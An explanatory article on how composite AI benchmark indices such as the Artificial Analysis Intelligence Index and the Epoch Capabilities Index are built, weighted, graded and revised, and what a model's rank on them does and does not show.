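# Composite AI indices and MLE-bench: how they are built and what a model's rank on them shows

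## What benchmark scores, leaderboards and composite indices are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring each attempt, that people use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be school arithmetic, exam questions, bugs in real software or simulated office projects that run for weeks. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. Because each benchmark tests only a narrow range of tasks, some organisations also publish a composite index, which gives each model one number computed from its scores on several benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index is an estimate of a model's underlying ability, inferred from its scores. MLE-bench is a single benchmark in which AI agents attempt 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Its headline figure is the medal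 rate, the share of competitions in which a submission would have earned at least a bronze medal.

Most readers of these tables want to know a model's capability, meaning what it can do across a stated range of tasks, including tasks not in the test. A score covers only the tasks in the test, so readers have to infer capability from it. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) compares a score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. People trust that height as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. AI evaluation mostly lacks an equivalent understanding of how scores relate to capability.

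People still make the inference and act on it. The technology news site VentureBeat treats benchmark results as a "decision-making tool" for companies choosing an AI system. Developers also use the results to guide their work, though *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes programmers who see a composite score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why. Regulators have started to include evaluation in their rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

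Composite indices can inform safety assessments. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed, among other dangers, whether its model Claude Mythos 5 could automate AI research, which might make AI progress self-accelerating. The company judged the model's capabilities to be "on the expected trendline of improvement". According to jc-aiwiki, a reader's wiki that summarises the assessment, this trendline tracked a composite capability score. The model scored 161.29, the highest value yet but in line with the long-run trend, and Anthropic read this as continued improvement without compounding acceleration. Outside testing by the evaluation organisation METR supported the same conclusion, so the index was only part of the case. However, an index built from other benchmarks might have put the same model above the trendline.

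### From one task to a rank

Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, is a benchmark of technical jobs at a computer's command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source code. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it a 10% weight in version 5.0.1 of the company's index.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, an evaluator places it in a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools, memory, search procedure and retries. The model and harness together make an agent, and the model it calls is the underlying model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together. An agent's leaderboard score therefore reflects both, although the leaderboard usually prints the model's name.

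A benchmark score alone doesn't show the computing budget or the harness. Artificial Analysis allows an agent 50 turns per task on one of its benchmarks and 500 on another. More reasoning effort generally raises scores at a higher cost, according to NAAIMES, and two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them reduces the amount of text the model can take in. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on placing many benchmarks on one scale, notes that the prompt, scaffold and amount of computing in a test often differ from those in real products. Some labels include part of this information. "GPT-5.5 (medium)", for example, gives the model and its effort setting but not the harness.

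When the agent stops, a grader scores the attempt. Terminal-Bench uses a suite of automatic tests that the work either passes or fails, so an attempt that is one line short of correct scores the same as an empty file. Sometimes the grader is wrong. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench which found that a task could require a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so an agent could do the task correctly and still fail. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader marked it as a failure.

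Some other benchmarks compare the answer with a stored one, and some have a second language model grade the work against a list of criteria. When there is no single right answer, a judge may compare two models' outputs and pick the better one. An Elo rating is a score fitted to the wins and losses from many such comparisons, so that the gap between two models' ratings implies a probability of winning. On the scale used in chess, a 100-point lead implies winning about 64% of the time.

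A model's results vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat the test and average the scores. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks three times, which makes 198 attempts, and the score is the share that pass. A model that passes the same 33 tasks every time gets around 50%, as does a model that passes any given task about half the time. The difference matters to someone who needs the job done on the first try, every day. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt will pass at least one of three attempts about 98% of the time, but all three only about 42% of the time.

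Averaging also discards which tasks a model passed. Truong and Koyejo describe benchmark results as a grid with a row for each model and a column for each question. A leaderboard keeps only one number per row, so it loses any pattern within the row, such as a model failing every question that involves dates.

The coding quarter of the Artificial Analysis index combines the Terminal-Bench result with that of FrontierCode 2.0, which tests code changes to open-source projects and has a 15% weight. One additional pass among the 198 Terminal-Bench attempts raises the whole index by about 0.05 points. The total doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, had a total of 26.0 on version 5.0, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the parts: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge.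 A model with 26 in all four categories would have had the same total, but the difference between the two models should matter to a law firm or a physics laboratory.

An index like Epoch's also loses the profile, though it is calculated differently. For each benchmark, it fits a difficulty (the ability at which a model's expected score is 50%) and a slope (how fast the expected score rises around that point). It then finds the single ability value for each model that best fits all the model's scores. Epoch AI gives the example of a model whose mathematics results match a value of 160 but whose overall value is 155 because it does less well elsewhere.

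Combining benchmark scores into one number loses more information when the benchmarks rank models differently. Effective dimensionality measures how many independent ways of ordering models a set of scores contains. If all nine benchmarks put the models in the same order, the effective dimensionality would be one, and a single number would preserve that order. If coding and science results ordered models independently, a single number would have to misplace some models on coding, science or both.

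The last step in making a leaderboard is to sort the models by score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that on October 23, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on the Epoch index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, eight points above its predecessor. The new model would also have ranked first with a lead of half a point, so a reader who sees only the order can't tell how large the lead is.

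### Why a high score may not mean much

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. For example, the top systems now have almost identical scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found saturation in nearly half, more often in the older ones.

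Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on a mathematics test and its answer key can score well by recalling the answers. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened, so *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls benchmark scores difficult to regard as reliable. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has launched a programme that does this, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

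Keeping test questions secret helps less against training to the benchmark, which means optimising a model for a benchmark's style and format without using its test questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high-school student to the SAT. The student has seen none of the real questions but would do just as well on a new test in the same format, so only a change of format would reveal the coaching.

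Even a clean and difficult test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and it has construct validity to the extent that models score higher on it because they reason better. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

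Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts performance on something other than the test. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four well-known tests of common sense, along with revised versions, and eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. After allowing for model size and general performance, the common-sense scores consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the eight tasks, most clearly one about characters' false beliefs and one about the physical consequences of actions. The models were fairly small and came from older families, and one task had only 31 items, so the study is weak evidence about today's leading systems, though it does show how to test a benchmark's predictive validity.

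A score can predict performance on other tasks (predictive validity) without measuring the ability it is meant to measure (construct validity). Truong and Koyejo adopt a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A model's release date would fail this definition because a date doesn't measure an ability, but it would still predict performance on many tasks because newer models tend to be better. An index might predict performance well for much the same reason.

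### Three questions about a rank

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments and argues that each kind of conclusion drawn from a score needs its own supporting conditions. The question "What does this model's rank show?" is therefore too broad to test directly, but it can be split into three narrower questions.

A rise in score does not by itself show a rise in capability, because scores also depend on how the test is built and run. When Artificial Analysis replaced the tests in its index with harder ones for version 4.0, the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported, though no model had got worse. A fair test of improvement keeps the index version, the harness and the computing budget fixed, and tries the newer model on questions it cannot have seen. If the gain shrinks or disappears on those questions, at least part of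 it came from something other than capability.

A buyer comparing two products needs to know whether a higher rank means a more capable model today. Scores can track progress accurately over two years and still not show this, because the differences between the leaders at any moment are far smaller than the progress since the year before. One way to test the ranking is to repeat the runs, draw different questions, swap one benchmark for another of the same kind or change the weights, and see whether the order stays the same.

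The only way to find out whether a model's rank predicts how well it does other work is to give models tasks from outside the benchmarks and grade the results. Hong and colleagues did this with the research organisation Epoch AI's own office tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short articles. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest average score, 65%, although GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on the Epoch index that month. Six models and 11 tasks are far too few to tell whether the index result or the office result was the unusual one.

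## Indices built as weighted averages: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is one of the simplest composite indices to calculate. Artificial Analysis multiplies each benchmark score by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a reader can trace almost every point in a model's total back to a particular test.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0.1, which has the same tests and weights as October's version 5.0 but improved grading for one physics benchmark. By early December the company's website named version 5.0.2, which also has nine evaluations. *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the company's page about one of the nine, lists a Terminal-Bench 4.1 with the same 66 tasks as Terminal-Bench 4.0 but updated grading programs. Version 5.0.2 is therefore probably another grading fix.

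### What goes into version 5.0.1

The index has four categories, each weighted 25%. AA-Briefcase, in which agents produce spreadsheets, memos and presentations for simulated business projects, makes up most of the knowledge-work category. AutomationBench-AA adds office tasks that span several applications, such as Gmail and Salesforce, and GDP.pdf adds questions about long professional documents. The coding category consists of FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. In the science category, agents carry out research workflows in Terminal-Bench-Science and solve research-level physics problems in CritPt. The general category combines AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of the expert-written academic test Humanity's Last Exam.

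| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks × runs | Grader | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 × 1 | Panel of AI models | Depends on Elo rating |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 × 1 | Program | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 × 5 | AI model | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 × 3 | Automatic tests and AI model | 0.11 |
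| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 × 3 | Automatic tests | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 × 3 | Automatic tests | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 × 5 | Official grading server | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 10% accuracy, 5% non-hallucination | 3,000 × 1 | AI model | 0.003 (accuracy only) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | AI model | 0.01 |

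The last column shows how much the index rises when a model that always failed a task starts to pass it on every run. One CritPt problem is worth as much as 25 questions on HLE-Diamond, or the accuracy points from 75 questions on AA-Omniscience, because the weights apply to whole benchmarks and the benchmarks differ greatly in size. The science quarter of the index depends on 110 tasks and the general quarter on 4,000, so a few lucky or unlucky results can move a model's science score much more than its general score.

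On each test, all models get the same harness and the same prompts, which contain no worked examples. The company's own harness, Stirrup, runs AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode, while mini-swe-agent runs the two terminal benchmarks. Identical treatment can still put some models at a disadvantage. In HLE-Diamond, 272 of the 1,000 questions include images. A model that can't take images gets only the text of those questions, but the company still grades it on all 1,000, which can lower its index score by up to 2.7 points. That penalty is reasonable for a buyer who needs a model to read diagrams, but misleading for one who only works with text.

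The effort setting varies between entries. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5.0 with a score of 58 at maximum effort, but scored 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much per task. This 23-point difference is nearly three times Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50, the best result from any company other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

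### Putting unlike scores on one scale

Most of the nine benchmarks produce a percentage, which can be multiplied directly by the benchmark's weight. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so a model that gains ten percentage points on it gains 1.5 points on the index. The same gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds one point. In version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and GPT-6 Astra scored 42%, which gave Opus an advantage of 0.6 index points. Opus lost the same amount on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 59% and Astra scored 63%.

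The percentages in the index don't all mean the same thing. On GDP.pdf, a response counts only if it meets all of the task's criteria, of which there are about 13. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 25% of its responses would count. At 95%, about 51% would. On the same assumption, the top score in version 5.0, 33%, corresponds to meeting about 92% of the criteria.

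AutomationBench-AA is more lenient because it gives partial credit for the objectives an agent completes, though an agent that breaks one of a task's rules gets zero for that task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. Counting only complete workflows would have lowered Astra's index score by 1.3 points.

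AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% in the index, and the non-hallucination rate, which is one minus the hallucination rate, has a weight of 5%. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. This can't be right, because the article also reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to more than 100%. The figures fit if the rate is wrong answers divided by all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. This definition also reproduces the article's net scores (correct answers minus wrong ones) to within a point.

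Claude Opus 4.5 got fewer questions right (43%) but had a lower hallucination rate (58%). Under the current weights, Gemini's results would be worth 5.4 points for accuracy and 0.6 for non-hallucination, while Claude's would be worth 4.3 and 2.1. Claude would score higher overall, 6.4 to 6.0, despite its lower accuracy. A model that declined every question would still get 5 points.

AA-Briefcase needs a conversion because its result is an Elo rating, which has no natural zero or maximum. Judges compare two models' submissions on the quality of the analysis and, separately, on presentation. They also check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and the company turns those results into simulated head-to-head matches. It then combines all three parts into one rating, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1000. The contribution to the index is

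index points = 15 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 15. GPT-5.5 (medium) therefore gets 3.75 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led AA-Briefcase in early December 2026 with 1811, gets 9.8. An additional 100 Elo points add 0.75 to the index, the same as five percentage points on FrontierCode. Even a model whose office work beats a rival's about 64% of the time therefore gains less than one index point from it.

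The 2000 in this formula matters as much as the 15% weight. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1000 instead, every Elo point between the formula's limits would count double. The current formula puts the leading models close together. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 139 Elo points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 in early December, which corresponds to about one index point. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which also has a 15% weight, Kimi was 29 percentage points behind the leader in version 5.0, which corresponds to more than four index points. A benchmark's influence on the ranking depends on how far it spreads the models apart as well as on its official weight.

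Elo ratings also shift as new models join the comparisons. To keep its totals stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in a model's total when it adds the model to the index. As Raschka (2026) points out, the rating on the model's own page can keep changing, so a total recalculated from current ratings may not match the official one. Freezing also means that two models' totals can include ratings from different months, when the models were compared with different opponents.

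### AI models as graders

Programs and automatic tests decide 40% of the index, and AI models grade the rest, wholly or partly. Evaluations worth 45% of the index each use a single OpenAI model as the AI grader. GPT-5.6 Luna grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, and GPT-6 Luna grades the part of FrontierCode that the tests don't cover. OpenAI also competes for the top of the ranking, so it is reasonable to worry about favouritism. However, these graders mostly check work against a stored answer or a specific criterion, which leaves little room for subjective judgement. On GDP.pdf, the grader also isn't told which model wrote the answer.

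Judges have more room for bias on AA-Briefcase, where they decide which of two reports has the deeper analysis or looks more professional. An AI judge might prefer work that resembles its own. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and balances the draws so that the three share the work evenly. If the Claude judge favoured Claude models, the bias would still affect verdicts, but only about a third of them. If all three judges favoured their own makers' models, companies with no judge on the panel, such as Moonshot and Meta, would be at a disadvantage.

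In version 4.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge for the office-work benchmark GDPval-AA, yet no Google model finished in the top three. GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. This is a little evidence against blatant favouritism, but the judge could still have raised Google's models by several places.

A change of grader can also move scores without any favouritism. In August 2026, for version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for three benchmarks and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth, a test of customer support in banking. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of the new grader from that of the updated banking test. Still, the gain is larger than the gap of about one point between first and second place in version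 5.0.

### How revisions changed the scores

The index dates from January 2024, and Artificial Analysis released ten versions of it in 2026. The table gives the top scores for five versions. These scores come from reports around each version's launch, except the version 3.0 score, which comes from the end of that version's run.

| Version | Launch | Top score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | 73 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2) | Added two tests of agents |
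| 4.0 | January 2026 | About 50 (GPT-5.2) | Replaced three saturated tests |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | Gave agent tasks more weight |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | Made the terminal tasks harder |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | Added new coding and science tests |

For version 4.0, the company removed MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming). The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.2 96.88% on AIME. The replacements included CritPt, on which the best score was then 11.6%. If a test on which a model scores 97% is replaced by one on which it scores 12%, at a weight of 10%, the model's total falls by 8.5 points. A few such replacements are enough to explain a fall from 73 to about 50.

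Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 on June 16 and described a shift towards agent tasks. The agents category rose from 25% to 34% of the index, while the general category fell from 25% to 18%. The company also removed IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, because it was saturated.

In version 4.2, released in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped another saturated test, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. That share rose to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0. The remaining 40% includes both terminal benchmarks, whose public tasks are more exposed to leaks.

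Harder tests also widen the score gaps between models. To make the hard version of CritPt, the company started with 70 problems and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. In version 5.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of eleven points. If both had also solved all of the dropped problems, they would have scored about 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of about six points.

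The change in tests may also partly explain why open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell further behind the leader. The best of them was 3 points behind in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5.0. (Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights.) Kimi's largest deficits were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which was in version 4.3.

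### Why the versions don't form a trend

A chart that joined the top scores from different versions would show AI getting worse between late 2025 and October 2026. Subtracting a fixed number of points at each revision wouldn't correct this, because the change in score differs between models and between revisions. Claude Fable 5 fell ten points, from 60 in version 4.1 to 50 in version 4.3. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Artificial Analysis (2026) placed one point behind Fable 5 in July, fell about twelve, to 47 in version 4.3. GPT-6 Astra then rose from 53 in version 4.3 to 57 in version 5.0.

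A revision can also change the order of models, because it affects their scores differently. Within two months, Claude Fable 5.1 went from leading GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2 to tying with it in version 4.3 and trailing it in version 5.0. The changes to the tests are a likely cause. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, a gap that amounts to 0.7 points on the index. For version 5.0 the company removed SciCode, a scientific programming test on which Fable 5.1 had done better. Measurement error may also have contributed, since the two models were so close.

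The change to version 4.0 had a similar effect. In version 3.0, according to the news site Aigazine, Gemini 3 Pro had 73 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 70. In version 4.0, Claude had 49 and Gemini had 48. Further down the table, MEO Advisors, a website that republishes the ranking, showed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on June 7, 2026. Nine days later, in version 4.1, DeepSeek was two points ahead, although the two rankings may not have used the same effort settings.

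Measuring a real trend with the Intelligence Index would require running the old models on the new tests. On November 2, 2026, Raschka found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that had a page on Artificial Analysis's site. Globaia, a website with a public chart of AI progress since 2023, switched from the index to the Epoch Capabilities Index that month because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models.

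Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index on the same day as version 5.0, which it describes as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. The company calculates it with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that works much like the Epoch index. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they haven't taken all the same tests. On its trends page, Artificial Analysis uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time and the Intelligence Index to compare current models.

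The blogger datamager built a similar scale from the company's published results and describes the version resets as "deliberate choices, not mistakes". The blogger also proposes rules for choosing tests, such as always keeping at least three that are too hard for the best models and replacing any that will probably saturate within six months.

### The case for and against fixed weights

The main advantage of fixed weights is that people can check them. A developer who wants to know why a model gained two points can multiply the nine scores by their weights. Every model takes the same tests, so a company can't improve its total by leaving out a benchmark on which its model does badly. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' totals, because the weights and Elo ratings stay fixed. By contrast, Epoch recalculates its whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia notes that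 earlier scores can shift by a few points. Some totals on Artificial Analysis' site are exceptions, because they are estimates used until the company has tested the model itself.

The main objection is that the weights are a judgement about what matters. They can affect which model ranks first because no model is best at everything. In version 5.0, six different models led at least one of the nine evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest total, led only three. The company has also changed its own judgement, giving the agents category 25% of the index in January 2026, 34% in June and 30% in September. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the industry knows much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests for the most advanced models.

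Artificial Analysis also has indexes for particular professions, which reuse most of the same evaluations but weight them by how often each ability comes up in the field's tasks. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of the main index but 35% of the strategy and operations index, so a gain of ten percentage points on it adds half a point to the main index and 3.5 points to the other. The legal index gives no weight to either coding benchmark, though coding makes up a quarter of the main index.

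A buyer with a narrow need may do better to ignore the total. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader in version 5.0 of the index, but it scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. That result is probably more useful than Kimi's overall rank to a company that mainly wants an agent to work at the command line.

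## Indices built by estimating a hidden ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare two AI models even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI uses scores from 41 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. The code is public, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so anyone can rerun the calculation. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch staff wrote with two Google DeepMind researchers. Google DeepMind funded the paper and the index ranks Google's models, but Epoch describes the index as its own independent product.

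### Linking models through a shared test

Models from different years have rarely taken the same tests, because evaluators seldom run a new model on a test where it would almost certainly get a near-perfect score, or an old model on one where it would score close to zero. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems. In the data that Epoch AI published for an early version of the index, neither model has a score on the other's test. The two scores can't be meaningfully compared, because OTIS Mock AIME is much harder than GSM8K.

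GPT-4o mini took both tests, so it can link the other two models.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Index value (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | No score | 116.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 126.1 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | No score | 87% | 150.0 |

GPT-4o mini beat Llama 2-70B on GSM8K, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4o mini on OTIS Mock AIME. If one ability determines success on both tests, GPT-5 is the most capable of the three and Llama 2-70B the least. GPT-4o mini's scores on the two tests also roughly indicate how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is.

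The distances between the models are harder to estimate than their order. They depend on how quickly scores rise with capability on each test, and four scores are too few to determine those rates along with three capabilities and two difficulties. Epoch gets the missing information from other models and benchmarks. Five models in the 2025 data were tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. They link the two tests only weakly, because near 0% or 100% a large difference in capability barely changes a score. The index therefore also needs tests of intermediate difficulty.

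### The formula

Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates a model's capability to its score on a benchmark through the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Here exp is the exponential function. When capability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1, so the expected score is 50%. As capability increases relative to difficulty, the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%. The formula comes from item response theory, which Artificial Analysis also uses for its Progress Index. Educational testers usually apply the theory to single questions, whereas Epoch applies it to a model's average score on a whole benchmark.

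Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

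A model with a capability of 140 is 5.4 points below the difficulty of both tests. For WeirdML, multiplying −0.08 by −5.4 gives 0.43, and exp(0.43) is 1.54, so the expected score is 1/2.54, or 39%. On ARC-AGI, the same model's expected score is 25%. Increasing the model's capability to 150 raises its expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

The last row is easier to work out with the formula turned round:

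log-odds of the expected score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

The odds of a score are the score divided by 100% minus the score, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 20% has odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of −1.39, while a score of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of +1.39. The difference in log-odds is 2.77, so going from 20% to 80% takes a rise of 2.77/0.08 ≈ 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 2.77/0.21 ≈ 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI.

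A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small increase in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most, and the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope and can separate models over a wider range of ability.

By the same arithmetic, if GPT-4o mini were the only model linking Llama 2-70B to GPT-5, a few unlucky answers on OTIS Mock AIME would add three points to the estimated distance between them. To match the table of three models exactly, the benchmark would need a slope of about 0.19 and a difficulty of about 140. GPT-4o mini's score of 7% would then place it 14 points below the difficulty, while a score of 4% would place it 17 points below.

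### Estimating all the numbers together

Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope from the scores because nobody can observe them directly. A program starts with a guess for every value, calculates the scores those values would produce, and adjusts the values to bring the calculated scores closer to the real ones. Changing one model's estimated capability affects the best estimate of a benchmark's difficulty, which in turn affects the estimated capability of every other model tested on that benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated 253 independent values from 1,324 scores, or about one value for every five scores. The scores came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks and covered less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of model and benchmark.

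Scores alone don't determine the scale. Expected scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by ten points, or if they all double and the slopes halve. The paper set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 165 isn't 10% more capable than one at 150.

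Benchmarks that nearly all models fail are hard to place on the scale. Suppose a model with a capability of 150 scores 2% on a new test. If the test has a slope of 0.21, its difficulty is about 169, but if the slope is 0.08, its difficulty is about 199. Only higher scores can show which slope is right. The paper warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because few models had done well on them.

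### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

The paper used least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for large values to keep the estimates stable. An error of ten percentage points therefore counts the same on a noisy benchmark as on a reliable one. The index originally used least squares too, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, but Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian fit.

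A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of a single best one. Sets that match the scores well appear more often. A model's published index value is its average capability across these sets. The middle 90% of the model's capability values form its 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's true capability if the statistical assumptions are right. Epoch assumes almost nothing about a model's capability before seeing its scores, and doesn't use the model's release date, developer or computing budget.

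Each benchmark also gets a noise term, which describes how far real scores typically fall from the expected ones:

typical deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

With a noise of 0.1, scores typically deviate by ten percentage points when the expected score is 50%, by six when it is 90% and by two when it is 99%. The estimates therefore depend less on benchmarks with erratic results. Small differences near the ends of the range also affect the estimates more than they did under least squares, because a two-point miss at 99% is about as surprising as a ten-point miss at 50%.

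The slope and the noise determine how precisely a single score measures a model's ability. If both tests in Epoch's example had a noise of 0.1, a score of around 50% on WeirdML would give a model's ability to within about five points, and the same score on ARC-AGI to within about two. *A benchmark is a sensor* applies a simpler version of this reasoning to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A score of 50% there implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, and the margin grows to 4 because the test separates models poorly near its ceiling.

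The Epoch index also has weights, but nobody sets them by hand, and they differ from model to model. ARC-AGI strongly influences the estimate for a model near 145 and has much less influence for one at 170. A reader can't work out by hand why a model gained two points, as they could with a weighted average, but a programmer can remove a score and rerun the public code.

| | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Current index |
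|---|---|---|
| Method | Least squares with a small penalty | Bayesian fit |
| Noise | Same for all benchmarks | Estimated for each benchmark |
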